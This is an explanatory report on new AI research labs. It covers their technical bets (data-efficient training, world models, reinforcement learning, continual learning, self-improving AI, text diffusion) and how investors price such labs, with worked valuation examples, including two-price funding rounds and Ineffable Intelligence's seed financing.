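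Other researchers are also studying how to train models on limited text. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) looks for a formula for the lowest loss that a given model size and amount of text can reach. The LessWrong essay describes work by Yang and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to write new documents related to its existing ones. Adding these to the training text produced up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times more real text would have produced.

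These gains are real but tiny compared with the goal. A 100,000-fold saving requires five successive tenfold improvements, and Kim and colleagues have not measured a single tenfold improvement in pretraining. Their largest experiment used 1.6 billion tokens, about 1/9,000 of the number used to train Llama 3.1, so it is uncertain whether the savings would hold at the scale of a commercial model.

Most of the methods also need less data only because they use more compute. Stanciuc reports that Flapping Airplanes wants to reduce both, which is much harder than what these experiments attempted.

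#### What can a model learn from a child's data?

The BabyLM Challenge, a research competition, limits entrants to 100 million words of training text, about as many as a child hears by age 13. In the first round, the winning models scored higher on the competition's tests than Llama 2, which Meta had trained on trillions of words. Many teams tried presenting the text from easiest to hardest, but mostly found that it didn't help.

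The tests concentrated on grammar and language understanding, where models learn the most from small amounts of text. In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) trained small models on speech recorded in the homes of 20 families with children under three. The recordings totaled 2.8 million tokens, perhaps as much as one child hears in a year. One model trained on all of them chose the grammatical sentence of a pair 67% of the time, up from an average of 55% when trained on a single family's recordings. On a test of basic knowledge about the world, it stayed at 50%, no better than guessing.

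A language model can start learning grammar from the amount of language a child hears. Learning about the world takes either far more text or another source of information, and companies building world models hope to provide that other source.

#### What is Flapping Airplanes trying?

The lab has said little about its methods. The Decoder reports that the lab is considering new loss functions (the measures of error that training tries to reduce) and possibly a replacement for gradient descent. Gradient descent, which is used to train nearly all modern AI, calculates how each parameter contributed to the error and adjusts that parameter to reduce the error.

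The LessWrong essay argues that a new procedure is unlikely to help much. Researchers have proposed improvements for over a decade, yet the frontier labs still widely use Adam, a version of gradient descent from 2014. Byrnes thinks the brain uses a much better learning method that nobody has found yet. No published experiment settles this question, which is the main reason informed people disagree about Flapping Airplanes.

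Radical Ventures lists the lab under "energy-based models". These score complete answers and search for the best one, whereas a language model builds its answer one token at a time. The founders don't mention the idea in their public remarks, and the backers describe a broader approach. Index Ventures writes of not being "locked into a single technical path", and Cahn expects bets in a variety of directions. An energy-based model could be one of those bets, since it would need a new loss function, but there is no good reason to describe the whole company that way.

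### World models

A world model predicts what will happen next in an environment, such as a room or a game, and how an action would change it. A robot with a good world model could simulate several actions and carry out the best one. AMI Labs, the company of Meta's former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, works on models that learn from video and other sensor data. World Labs, founded by the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li, generates three-dimensional scenes.

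LeCun's preferred design turns each video frame into a compact summary and predicts the next summary. It doesn't predict every pixel of the next frame because most of the detail, such as the movement of leaves, is unpredictable and irrelevant. Assran, Bardes and colleagues, including LeCun, tested this design at Meta in *V-JEPA 2* (2025). They trained a model on more than a million hours of internet video and then on 62 hours of video from robots. The model could then plan how a robot arm should pick up and place objects in laboratories that were not in its training data.

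The LessWrong essay's main example is Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap described in 2025. It learned to simulate the video game Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play, then practised inside that simulation. It became the first AI to obtain diamonds, a task that takes thousands of steps, without practising in the real game. It did substantially better than earlier systems that used 100 times more data. Only 100 of the 2,500 hours needed a record of which keys the player pressed, which is encouraging because most online video has no such record.

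Minecraft is much simpler than the world, and nobody has yet built a world model that covers as many subjects as a language model does. Waymo and Tesla already train their driving software inside world models, but they have still needed a lot of real driving. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles by themselves, and Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion with its software. According to the essay, this is due more to the small computers that fit in a car than to the world models. If that's right, better world models alone won't remove the need for so much real driving.

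### Reinforcement learning in simulated environments

Ineffable Intelligence wants to use reinforcement learning to go beyond what people already know. In reinforcement learning, an AI system tries something, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. The company's founder, David Silver, led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, and AlphaZero, which learned Go and chess by playing against itself, without human games to copy. Radical summarises the argument as a belief that language models only compress and recombine human knowledge, while a system that can test its own ideas can discover new things.

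Reinforcement learning clearly works when a computer can check the answer. During 2025 it became a central part of how the frontier labs train models for mathematics and programming. But those models are first pretrained on human text, and Patel argues that they need to be, because a model with no chance of finding a correct answer never receives a reward to learn from.

Starting from nothing also takes a huge amount of practice. AlphaZero played about 40 million games against itself, according to Byrnes. AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the strategy game StarCraft II, needed the equivalent of 13,300 years of play, even after studying 18 years of human games. That much practice is feasible in a fast simulation, but no one can simulate a business negotiation or a clinical trial nearly as accurately as a game.

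Newer systems practise much less in the real environment. EfficientZero V2, which Wang and colleagues published in 2024, learned Atari video games from about two hours of play each and scored 2.43 times the human level on average. It beat people at 15 of 26 games, mostly ones that reward quick reactions. But in Private Eye, where a player has to explore for a long time before scoring, it scored 100 and people scored about 70,000. Scientific discovery is probably more like Private Eye, because it involves long searches with few rewards along the way.

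### Continual learning

A language model stops learning when its training ends. It can use a document supplied during a conversation, but its parameters don't change, so the next conversation starts from the same place. Adaption Labs, co-founded by Cohere's former head of research, Sara Hooker, aims to build AI that keeps adapting after release. The Decoder reports that Core Automation, the company of former OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek, has the same goal and also aims to reduce the amount of data needed a hundredfold.

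New training tends to damage a model's old skills. The same parameters store many things, so adjusting them for a new customer's paperwork can make the model worse at arithmetic. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Developers can avoid it by mixing old training data with the new, but that is slow and expensive to do for every user every day. A model would also have to learn from very few examples, since a single workplace produces little data. This overlaps with the problem Flapping Airplanes is working on.

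Some evidence suggests that changing a model's parameters while it runs can be useful. The LessWrong essay cites Tandon and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to keep adjusting its parameters as it processed text. The effect was similar to how ordinary models use the text they are given, which is still far short of remembering a job for months.

Ordinary models may also need less of this than the neolabs assume. The essay points out that a frontier model can often use unfamiliar software correctly after reading the manual once. If it can keep good notes and reread them, customers may not care whether its parameters have changed. Notes are less likely to be enough for skills that take a lot of practice.

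### AI that improves AI

Recursive Superintelligence wants AI systems to design their own successors, each of which would be better at designing the next. Mirendil, which raised $200 million in June 2026, has a similar goal.

Jeff Clune, one of Recursive's founders, had already worked on a small version of this. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a programming agent that could rewrite its own code. The agent kept a collection of its earlier versions, modified them and tested each new version on real programming problems. Its score on SWE-bench, a standard set of such problems, rose from 20% to 50%. But it changed only the tools and instructions around an existing language model, not the model itself, which another company had trained.

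Supporters believe automated research could solve the other problems along the way. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that AI could first become superhuman at AI research inside a data centre and then invent a learning method that needs no more data than a person does. If so, Flapping Airplanes' work might be unnecessary. Patel says the frontier labs have much the same plan, and that it depends on whether AI that learns inefficiently can discover how to learn more efficiently.

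Automating AI research is the hardest bet for a small company to win. The best model a neolab can use for this work today is probably one from a frontier lab, and the frontier labs have better models that they haven't released and far more compute for testing ideas.

### Text diffusion

Nearly every leading language model writes one token at a time, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 consecutive steps. Inception, Stefano Ermon's company, uses diffusion, the method behind many image generators. Its models start with a rough version of a whole block of text and correct many tokens at each step. If 50 steps are enough for the same 1,000 tokens, the model needs a twentieth as many steps, although each one takes more calculation.

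Inception reported in *Mercury* (2025) that its small diffusion model for programming produced 1,109 tokens a second on an Nvidia H100 chip, and that its models were up to ten times faster than competitors designed for speed. But no diffusion model yet matches the best conventional models on the hardest tasks.

Diffusion may also help when data is scarce. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) cites research that found text diffusion models resist overfitting on repeated text much better than conventional models. This is probably because they fill in different missing words on every pass, so the same sentence becomes a slightly different exercise each time. The paper looks for ways to give conventional models the same benefit, so other developers might get it without switching to diffusion.

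### What would success look like, and could a frontier lab copy it?

| Bet | A convincing result | How quickly a frontier lab could copy it |
|---|---|---|
| Less data | A model trained on 1% of the usual data does as well across many tests as one trained on all of it | Quickly if it is a change of settings, more slowly if it replaces gradient descent |
| World models | A robot does unfamiliar tasks in ordinary homes after a few hours of practice | Fairly quickly for the software, since Google already builds world models, but robot data takes time to collect |
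| Simulated environments | A system with no human examples makes a discovery that experts confirm outside the simulation | Quickly for the method, more slowly for the simulators |
| Continual learning | A model gets better at a job over several months without losing other skills | Quickly, because frontier labs have many more users to learn from |
| AI that improves AI | Several generations in a row each make a larger improvement with the same compute | Very quickly, as they are already trying |
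| Text diffusion | A diffusion model equals the best conventional models at a fraction of the cost | Quickly, as Google showed an experimental one, Gemini Diffusion, in May 2025 |

These are judgements, and they assume that the frontier lab knows what the neolab did. Open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Patel thinks this is because competitors can copy a model's knowledge by collecting its answers. They can't learn its training methods that way, so a secret method might give a lab a longer-lasting advantage than good data would.

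A lab with no sales may have to publish its results to show progress, and that helps competitors. Kim and colleagues released their code and training records, and a frontier lab could try their weight decay setting in its next experiment. A new learning procedure would take longer to adopt because the frontier labs' software is built around gradient descent, but they could run it on more data and bigger computers than the company that invented it could.

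## How do investors put a price on a company with no revenue?

Venture investors usually start by estimating what a company might be worth if its plan works, then reduce that figure for the risk of failure, the years of waiting and the shares that later investors will take. For a neolab, almost every number in this calculation is a guess, and changing the guesses can change the price by a factor of hundreds. Investors therefore also consider who the founders are, what a larger company might pay for the team and how much money the lab wants.

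### Why a cash-flow forecast gives little guidance

The textbook way to value a company is to forecast the cash it will produce each year, discount each amount for the time its owner has to wait, and add up the results. At a discount rate of 20%, $120 due in one year is worth $100 today, and so is $144 due in two. This works well for a business with years of steady sales, because the forecast can start from those.

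Suppose a lab will lose $500 million a year for eight years and then, if its research has worked, be worth $300 billion. At a discount rate of 20% a year, the losses come to about $1.9 billion in today's money and the $300 billion comes to about $70 billion. The lab is therefore worth minus $1.2 billion if the chance of success is 1%, and $5.1 billion if the chance is 10%. Even with a careful forecast of the lab's spending, the valuation depends mostly on a guess about whether the research will work.

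Biotech investors also pay for years of research before any sales, but they can estimate the odds of success from the many drugs that companies have already tested. Etzioni writes in GeekWire that a drug that has not yet entered human trials has less than a 10% chance of reaching the market. Neolabs have no such record. Radical Ventures calls OpenAI and Anthropic "existence proofs" that a new team can reach the frontier, but those two successes don't show whether a neolab's chance is 1% or 20%.

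Most venture capitalists don't rely on discounted cash flow even for ordinary startups. *How do venture capitalists make decisions?* (Gompers, Gornall and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 885 investors at 681 firms. Only 22% of the firms used net present value, the standard form of the method, while an earlier survey had found that 75% of large companies' finance chiefs always or almost always did. Among firms that specialise in young companies, 31% made no cash-flow forecast at all, and 48% said they often made gut decisions. These firms also said that only about a quarter of the companies they invested in met their projections. Many respondents were recruited through three business schools that teach discounted cash flow, so its use across the industry may be even lower.

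### The venture method

The usual alternative skips the yearly forecast and looks only at the exit, the sale or stock-market listing that lets investors turn their shares into money:

price today = chance of success × exit value × share kept after dilution ÷ required growth over the holding period

The share kept is the fraction of an investor's original percentage that remains after later funding rounds. The required growth is how many times over the investment must grow to earn the investor's desired yearly return. The simplest version treats a failed company as worth nothing. The resulting price is a post-money valuation.

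Suppose that success for Flapping Airplanes means a $300 billion exit, since Radical says today's leading labs are valued in the hundreds of billions. Suppose also that investors keep half their original percentage stake and want a 20% annual return for eight years, which would multiply their money by 1.2^8, or 4.3. If success were certain, the company would be worth $300 billion × 0.5 ÷ 4.3, or $34.9 billion today.

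January's price of $1.5 billion is 4.3% of that, so it is fair if the lab has about a 4% chance of success. October's price of $6 billion is fair if the chance is about 17%. (If the $6 billion excludes the new money, the post-money valuation is $7 billion and the chance has to be 20%.) If the lab succeeds, January investors get back 100 times their money and October investors 25 times.

The lab's investors have not published their own assumptions, but data from other startups can help test the ones used here. Dealroom's *The 2026 Deep Tech Report* (2026) covers startups built on new science or engineering. The median American company in the report sells a 22% stake in its Series A round, 19% in Series B, 16% in Series C and 11% in a later round. A seed investor who buys no more shares keeps 0.78 × 0.81 × 0.84 × 0.89, or 47%, of the original percentage, and a Series A investor keeps 61%. Assuming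 that investors keep half is therefore about right for the January investors and slightly pessimistic for the October ones. But the median late round in the report is only $42 million, and an AI lab may need many more rounds than usual to pay for compute.

A return of 20% a year is close to what venture firms advertise to the people whose money they manage. In the survey, the advertised return averaged about 24% after fees, and the median was 20%. Firms also said they required an average of 31% a year from individual investments, but Gompers and colleagues suspect that some meant the return if the company succeeds. Combining 31% with a separate chance of failure would count the same risk twice.

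Many investors use an even simpler test, the multiple of their money they could get back. Early-stage investors in the survey wanted 7.5 times on average. If their ownership percentage halves after they invest, a company they bought into at a $1.5 billion valuation has to reach $22.5 billion to return that much, and one at $6 billion has to reach $90 billion.

### Changing the assumptions

Each row of this table changes one assumption and leaves the others as they were.

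| Assumption changed | Chance needed at $1.5 billion | Chance needed at $6 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 17.2% |
| Exit of $100 billion | 12.9% | 51.6% |
| Exit of $1 trillion | 1.3% | 5.2% |
| Investors keep 30% of their percentage | 7.2% | 28.7% |
| Investors keep 70% | 3.1% | 12.3% |
| Return of 10% a year | 2.1% | 8.6% |
| Return of 30% a year | 8.2% | 32.6% |
| Exit after 5 years | 2.5% | 10.0% |
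| Exit after 12 years | 8.9% | 35.7% |

The expected exit value matters most. At a $6 billion valuation, an investor who expects a $1 trillion exit needs to believe the research has at least a one-in-twenty chance of working, while one who expects a $100 billion exit needs to believe it will probably work.

Changing all the assumptions at once has a far larger effect. Two investors who agree that the lab has a 10% chance of success could still value it at $43 billion or about $130 million, depending on whether they use the most or least favourable value of each assumption in the table. These extremes are unlikely because the assumptions are connected. A lab on its way to $1 trillion would probably have to sell more shares and take longer than one on its way to $100 billion. Even so, an investor who likes the founders can find plausible assumptions to support almost any price they ask for.

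Investors can use the formula to rule out some prices. Leonis Capital's report, in the version Sina Tech published, compares two hypothetical labs that both end up worth $100 billion. One is valued at $32 billion and needs another $15 billion before it can sell anything, so its current investors would make about 2.5 times their money. The other is valued at $1 billion and needs another $300 million, so its investors would make about 87 times theirs. These results are consistent with each lab raising the extra money at twice its current valuation, which would leave investors with 81% of their original ownership share in the expensive lab and 87% in the cheap one.

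Even if the research succeeds, a return of 2.5 times over eight years is only 12% a year. The expensive lab is therefore a bad investment for anyone who wants 20% a year and expects a $100 billion exit. Leonis calculates that the lab's investors would need an exit of nearly $400 billion to make ten times their money.

### How much more confident did investors have to become?

The fourfold rise from 4.3% to 17.2% in nine months overstates the increase in confidence, because by October the assumed exit was nine months closer and the January investors had already been diluted once. If the January investors keep half of their percentage in the end, the October investors keep 60% of theirs. After correcting for both, and treating both valuations as post-money, the chance needed in October is 12.5%, about 2.9 times the January figure.

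The odds of success rise from about 1:22 to about 1:7. To justify that change under Bayes' rule, what investors learned in those nine months would have to be about three times as likely if the lab is going to succeed as if it is going to fail. A good experimental result could easily be that informative. If the founders showed one to investors privately, the higher price may be reasonable.

The price could also have risen without any news about the research. If the chance stayed at 4.3%, investors could justify a $6 billion price by raising their estimate of the exit value from $300 billion to about $870 billion. Or they could have accepted a lower return because other firms wanted the shares. The price alone can't show which of these happened.

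### The right to invest again

The basic formula leaves out investors' freedom to wait for results before they spend more. This freedom is a kind of option, a right to act later without an obligation to do so.

Suppose a research project costs $200 million and has a 10% chance of working. If it works, another $2 billion turns it into a business worth $15 billion. Investors who must commit all $2.2 billion at the start can expect to lose money, because 10% of $15 billion is only $1.5 billion. Investors who can wait for the result spend the $2 billion only if the research works, so for their $200 million they get, on average, 10% of $13 billion, or $1.3 billion. Ignoring interest, being able to stop changes an expected loss of $700 million into an expected gain of $1.1 billion.

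Venture investors protect this option in their contracts. A pro rata right lets an investor buy enough of the next round to keep its percentage. If the valuation was post-money, the January investors in Flapping Airplanes held 12% and would have had to buy $120 million of the $1 billion October round to keep that share. Firms surveyed by Gompers and colleagues were less willing to negotiate pro rata rights than any other term, including valuation.

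A pro rata right lets existing investors buy shares in a later round at the new price. If that price already reflects the good news, the right is worth little. It is worth more when a successful company has more willing investors than shares to sell, or when existing investors know something about the research that new investors don't.

The option also depends on getting useful results before the next payment is due. Biotech investors often release money in stages, each tied to a scientific result. Etzioni points out that neolab investors tend to pay one large sum at the start, which leaves them with less to withhold if the research goes badly. Flapping Airplanes is a partial exception, since its January round supplied only 15% of the $1.18 billion it had raised by October.

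### What a larger company would pay for the team

A lab whose research fails can still be worth something to a company that wants its staff. Radical treats an acquihire, or a sale of the lab to a large company, as the normal outcome for a neolab. Leonis thinks this limits investors' losses and helps explain the prices of the cheaper labs.

Suppose that if Flapping Airplanes' research fails, there is a 50% chance that a larger company buys the lab after three years and investors get their money back. The chance of success needed to justify a $6 billion valuation then falls from 17.2% to 12.9%, and the chance needed for a $1.5 billion valuation falls from 4.3% to 3.1%.

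If the investors hold preferred stock on the usual terms, they would all recover their money in a sale at $1.18 billion, less than a fifth of the October valuation. That is still about $49 million for each of roughly 24 employees. Some buyers do pay about this much for a specialist lab. NEA's *The AI Neolab Wild West* reports that the software company SAP committed more than €1 billion in May 2026 to bring in Prior Labs, which makes models for tables of data.

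Radical warns against relying on a buyer to rescue a lab. Few companies are natural buyers, and most of the largest technology companies have already partnered with a lab. Regulators are looking more closely at acquihires, and some deals give a lab's investors little or nothing.

Flapping Airplanes may also have less of this protection than a lab full of famous researchers, because a buyer would have less reason to pay a high price for its little-known recruits if the research produced nothing. Success would make the team much more valuable, but investors would then need the protection less.

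### How the size of the round sets the price

Investors often set the price with a simpler calculation. The founders decide how much money they need and agree with the investors on what share of the company to sell. Dividing the amount raised by that share gives the post-money valuation. In the survey, 63% of early-stage firms said they set valuations this way, and they aimed to own 20% of a company on average.

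Dividing the size of the round by the investors' usual stake accounts for most of Flapping Airplanes' October price. The lab was raising $1 billion, and early-stage investors usually want about 20%, which implies a price of $5 billion. Dealroom's median of 22% for a Series A round implies $4.5 billion. Bloomberg reported $6 billion. If that figure is post-money, the investors accepted 16.7%.

The usual rule explains less of the January price. Selling 20% for $180 million would value the company at $900 million, but the January investors accepted 12%, below the 14% that marks the bottom quarter of Dealroom's seed rounds. That made the valuation about two thirds higher than the rule would suggest.

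Founders have a good reason to limit the share they sell. If a lab sold 40% in each of three rounds, its founders and staff would be left with less than 22%, and the lab would probably still need money. A lab with a very large compute budget therefore needs a very large valuation to raise enough money without selling most of itself. Radical lists this among the main risks for neolabs, since a lab that can't get a high enough price may be unable to pay for its next stage of research.

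The calculation doesn't show that the company is worth the price, because the result depends on how much money the lab raises, and that depends partly on how much investors offer. Founders who need $500 million may well take $1 billion if several firms want to invest, and selling the usual percentage of the company for twice the money doubles the valuation.

### Do investors really pay for the team?

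In a survey of venture capital firms, 95% called the management team an important factor in choosing investments, and 47% called it the most important. Among early-stage investors, 53% ranked the team first, compared with 12% for the product and 7% for the business model. They most often looked for ability in a team, followed by industry experience.

People don't always know why they make decisions, so an experiment is better evidence than their own explanations. *Attracting Early Stage Investors* (Bernstein, Korteweg and Laws, 2017) tested how investors responded to real startups on AngelList, a website that introduces startups to individual investors. The site regularly emailed investors about promising companies. Each email described the company's idea and could also include information about its founding team, its progress (such as revenue or users) and its existing investors. The site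 included each of these only if it was impressive enough. For the team, that could mean a degree from Stanford, Harvard or MIT, or a previous job at a company like Google.

For eight weeks in the summer of 2013, the researchers randomly removed some of this information, so two investors could receive emails about the same company that differed only in whether they mentioned the founders' backgrounds. According to Bernstein and colleagues' 2014 draft, the site sent 16,981 emails about 21 startups to 4,494 investors, and nearly half of the emails were opened.

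Investors clicked through to the company's profile from 16.5% of the emails they opened. Information about the team raised this rate by 2.2 percentage points, a 13% increase. Information about progress raised it by 1.6 points and information about existing investors by 1 point, but neither result was statistically significant. Investors with no previous investments responded to all three categories, while experienced ones responded only to information about the team.

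The draft also tested whether investors saw a strong team merely as a sign of a good idea. If so, investors who knew the startup's industry should have cared less about the founders, because they could judge the idea themselves. But they responded to the founders just as strongly as other investors did. Bernstein told Stanford Graduate School of Business that investors who can judge an idea still need the right people to carry it out.

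The experiment shows that a strong CV attracts investors' attention, but not that progress is unimportant to them. An effect of 1.6 points is not much smaller than one of 2.2, and a larger experiment might have found that both were real. Clicking is also a much smaller commitment than investing, although investors who clicked were 3 to 6 points more likely to invest. Among startups that named a valuation, the median was $5 million, 1/300 of Flapping Airplanes' January valuation. Investors about to spend $100 million can demand much more information than an email contains.

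### What seems to move neolab prices

Leonis studied 119 neolabs and their 284 founders. It argues that neolabs' valuations respond to different news than other startups' do. A software company's valuation changes with its sales and how many customers it keeps. A drug company's changes as its drug passes each phase of clinical trials, and outsiders can compare the drug with others that reached the same phase. Neolabs have technical milestones too, but each lab chooses its own and keeps most of the results private.

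According to Leonis, the founders' careers influence the price when a lab starts. The price may rise later if a leading researcher joins, a supplier promises a large amount of compute, the lab announces a partnership, or the founders show investors internal test results. Most of these are inputs to the research rather than results.

Investors also treat a fast-rising valuation as a good sign. Leonis calls this circular, because enthusiasm for one round becomes a reason to pay more in the next. Its main example is Thinking Machines, which sought a $50 billion valuation, four times its previous one, without any comparable change in the public evidence about its research. That round failed, which shows that there is a limit to the process.

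Leonis thinks researchers are the scarcest resource. It estimates that only a few thousand people in the world can credibly lead the training of a near-frontier model. A neolab trying to hire one from OpenAI or DeepMind may have to compete with a retention offer of tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. A lab with a high valuation can offer shares worth that much on paper. In this account, the valuation is partly a recruiting tool, because a higher one can help a lab hire the team that justifies it.

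Different kinds of investors may also have good reasons to pay different prices. Leonis sorts the 119 labs by how much it costs to test their ideas and how quickly a success would bring in revenue.

| Cost of testing the idea | Time to revenue | Labs | Share of money raised | Most natural funder, according to Leonis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Long | 60 | 60% | Governments and very rich individuals |
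| High | Short | 24 | 30% | Large companies that can use the technology |
| Low | Short | 26 | 8% | Venture capital firms |
| Low | Long | 9 | 2% | Universities and charities |

Governments and chipmakers can pay more than the formula would justify for a venture fund, because a government may value a national AI industry and a chipmaker may gain a customer. A venture fund that pays the same price gets only the shares. By this account, just 8% of the money has gone to labs that suit ordinary venture capital.

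This is the most detailed explanation of neolab pricing available, but it relies heavily on examples. They show that prices can move before any public result appears, though not how much a particular founder's CV adds to a valuation or how much investors learned in private.

### Can reputation and demand predict research success?

Investors may be paying for things that have little to do with whether the research will work. A famous founder or strong demand from other investors can raise the price of a lab whose central idea is wrong.

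Etzioni says that investors in the twelve companies on his list are "pricing CVs, not products". Nearly all the founders came from DeepMind, OpenAI, Berkeley or Stanford, and about four fifths had PhDs. But the list includes only companies that had already reached a billion-dollar valuation. To measure how much these CVs help founders raise money, one would also have to count people with similar careers who tried and failed. Even a perfect link between CVs and prices would not be evidence of research success.

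Investors can reasonably consider a researcher's record because, unlike a degree or a job title, it can include discoveries. David Silver's work on AlphaGo is evidence that Silver can choose a hard problem and solve it. But Silver did that work at DeepMind, with colleagues and computers that a new company may not have, and a neolab needs a second breakthrough of a different kind. Most neolabs are less than three years old, so it is too early to tell whether those with the most distinguished founders do better.

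Research on ordinary startups offers mixed evidence on whether investors should choose companies by their teams. Bernstein, Korteweg and Laws argue that doing so is rational, partly because experienced and successful investors do it. In the survey, 96% of firms said the team had contributed to their successes and 92% said it had contributed to their failures, though they may have emphasized the team because it was what they had chosen to invest in. But the 2014 draft describes a study by Kaplan, Sensoy and Strömberg that followed 50 venture-backed companies from their early business plans to the stock market. The companies usually stayed in the same line of business, while many of their managers left. Every company in that study had succeeded, so it can't show whether the original founders were necessary.

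Investors also value founders who can attract other good people. GV writes that Ben Spector has had a "proven gravitational pull for talent" since MIT. This ability helps a research company, and investors can check it more easily than a theory of learning. But it makes success more likely only if the lab's idea can work.

Demand from other investors is useful evidence only if they reached their views separately. Suppose an investor gives a lab a 5% chance of success, and another firm is twice as likely to be interested in a lab that will succeed as in one that will fail. That firm's interest should raise the estimate to 9.5%. Interest from a second firm with its own evidence should raise it to 17.4%, but if the second firm just followed the first, the estimate should stay at 9.5%. Etzioni found ten to twenty investors in each of the rounds on his list. If most of them talked to the same people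 and admired the same CVs, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it looks.

According to Rothschild & Co, Strebulaev and Jackson ranked venture capitalists using data on more than 230,000 investments over 30 years and found that 5% of them had made about 90% of the industry's profits. This could mean that a few investors are very good at choosing companies and deserve more attention than others. But a few very successful companies produce most venture profits, so the investors who owned them would be far ahead even if everyone had chosen at random.

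Well-known investors can also improve a startup's chances after they buy. In *Do Startups Benefit from Their Investors' Reputation?*, Bernstein, Mehta and colleagues randomly varied what job seekers saw about startups on AngelList's recruitment site. The same startup attracted significantly more interest when the site mentioned that it had a top-tier investor, especially if the company was young. The names of Sequoia and Index may therefore help a lab that depends on hiring. News that a startup had recently raised money made no difference, although the experiment didn't test the appeal of the valuable shares that Leonis describes.

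Investors may also pay a price that they think is too high. More than 90% of the firms in the Gompers survey, carried out years before the neolabs, said that startups valued above $1 billion were overvalued. Just under 40% of the firms had invested in such a startup, and they were as likely as the rest to say that these startups were overvalued. Gompers and colleagues call it a puzzle that investors keep buying. Some may hope that one huge success will make up for overpaying elsewhere, or expect the next investor to pay even more. Others may be relying on the special rights attached to their preferred stock.

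## What does the announced valuation measure?

An announced valuation is usually the highest price paid per share in the latest round, multiplied by the company's total number of shares. That price can be far above the average investors paid, because some may have bought shares for much less a few weeks earlier. The valuation also prices employees' common shares as if they carried the same rights as investors' preferred shares, and it may include money that investors have promised but not yet paid.

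### How a company sells one round at two prices

In a two-price round, investors buy separate parts, or tranches, of essentially the same funding round at different prices. Foley's *The Art of the Two-Step*, an essay by the Silicon Valley deal lawyer Louis Lehot, describes a gap of three to eight weeks between the two sales, though sometimes it is only a few days.

Suppose a lab's founders and staff hold 8 million shares.

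1. A well-known venture firm, the lead investor, puts in $20 million at $10 a share and gets 2 million new shares. The lab is now worth $100 million on paper.
2. Two weeks later the lab sells 2.5 million more shares at $80 each, raising $200 million. The lead investor buys $20 million of these and other investors buy the remaining $180 million.
3. There are now 12.5 million shares. At $80 each they come to $1 billion, so the lab announces that it has raised money at a $1 billion valuation.

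The lead investor paid $40 million for 2.25 million shares, or 18% of the lab. The other investors paid $180 million for the same number of shares.

The blended valuation counts both sales. Investors paid $220 million for 4.5 million shares, or 36% of the company, so the blended valuation is $220 million ÷ 0.36, or $611 million. The same calculation for the lead investor alone gives $222 million, less than a quarter of the announced figure.

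The lead investor agrees because it gets a large stake cheaply and its $40 million is worth $180 million on paper within weeks. The paper gain makes its fund look good to the people whose money it manages, although nobody has yet offered to buy its shares.

The founders keep 64% of the company, compared with about 74% if they had raised the same $220 million with everyone paying $80. In effect, they give up ten percentage points in exchange for the lead investor's name and help. The name may persuade the others to pay $80, and a billion-dollar valuation can attract staff and customers. Two-price rounds also save time by combining two rounds into one. According to *Why AI startups are selling the same equity at two different prices* (2026), Powered by AI's repost of a TechCrunch article, the most sought-after startups used to raise several rounds in quick succession at rising prices, which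 distracted the founders from their work.

The later investors pay the highest price, but they may have no chance of a lower one. Some will think $1 billion is fair for a company that a famous firm has just backed, and others may not know that anyone paid less. Their shares normally let them get their money back first if the company is sold, which makes overpaying less risky. Lehot advises investors in the second tranche to ask those in the first what has changed since the first tranche was sold.

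Lehot considers a higher price defensible if a startup signs a major customer or gets an important test result between the two sales. A neolab has no customers to sign, so a higher price would have to rest on news about research, staff or computing power.

### The case of Ineffable Intelligence

David Silver's London lab, Ineffable Intelligence, announced its funding in April 2026. Cooley's *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026), a statement from the company's law firm, gives a post-money valuation of $5.1 billion and names Sequoia and Lightspeed as the lead investors. It doesn't mention an earlier sale, which Forbes reported in June in an article that Huxiu republished in Chinese. According to Forbes, Ineffable had sold $11 million of shares about a month before the seed financing, at a pre-money valuation of about $55 million.

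The number of shares doesn't affect the result, so it is easiest to assume that Ineffable started with 55 million, which makes the first price $1 a share.

| | First sale | Second sale |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-money valuation | $55 million | $4 billion |
| Shares that already existed | 55 million | 66 million |
| Price per share | $1.00 | $60.61 |
| Money raised | $11 million | $1.1 billion |
| New shares | 11 million | 18.15 million |
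| Final stake in the company | 13.1% | 21.6% |

The price per share rose about 61-fold. Forbes's figure of "more than 70x" comes from dividing one pre-money valuation by the other ($4 billion ÷ $55 million = 73) without accounting for the 11 million shares created in between. The actual increase may be slightly below 61-fold, because companies often set aside new shares for employees before a large round. If Ineffable reserved 10% of the company this way, the price rose about 53-fold.

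After both sales there are 84.15 million shares, and investors hold 29.15 million of them, or 34.6%. They paid $1.111 billion in total. Dividing that by 34.6% gives a blended valuation of about $3.2 billion, well below the announced $5.1 billion.

The first sale brought in 1% of the money but accounts for 38% of the investors' shares. The stake sold for $11 million was worth about $667 million at the second price. The British Business Bank, which the UK government owns, invested $20 million in the $1.1 billion round, according to IFA Magazine's *British Business Bank and Sovereign AI invest into AI superintelligence company*. At the announced valuation, that bought about 0.4% of Ineffable, while the first investors paid roughly half as much for 13%.

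#### Was it really one round?

The blended figure makes sense only if the two sales can be treated as one. Early investors in a successful startup pay much less than later ones, and people don't usually average the prices, because the company changed between the sales. Ineffable had little time to change, so the case for averaging its prices is stronger.

Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, reports that the Canadian entrepreneur Geordie Rose set up the company in November 2025. Silver became a director in January 2026, after leaving DeepMind. CorpSignals' *Ineffable Intelligence Ltd*, a summary of the official UK filings, lists share issues on March 12, April 7 and May 8. Those dates fit the gap of about a month that Forbes reported, but the summary gives no prices, so it doesn't confirm the amounts.

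Silver had been running the lab for about two months before the first of these share issues. His reputation, the main thing investors were paying for, was the same in March as in April. The first investors may have agreed their price earlier, when it was less certain that the lab would attract a billion dollars, and they deserve some reward for taking that risk. But it seems unlikely that the risk fell enough in a month to justify a 61-fold increase in price.

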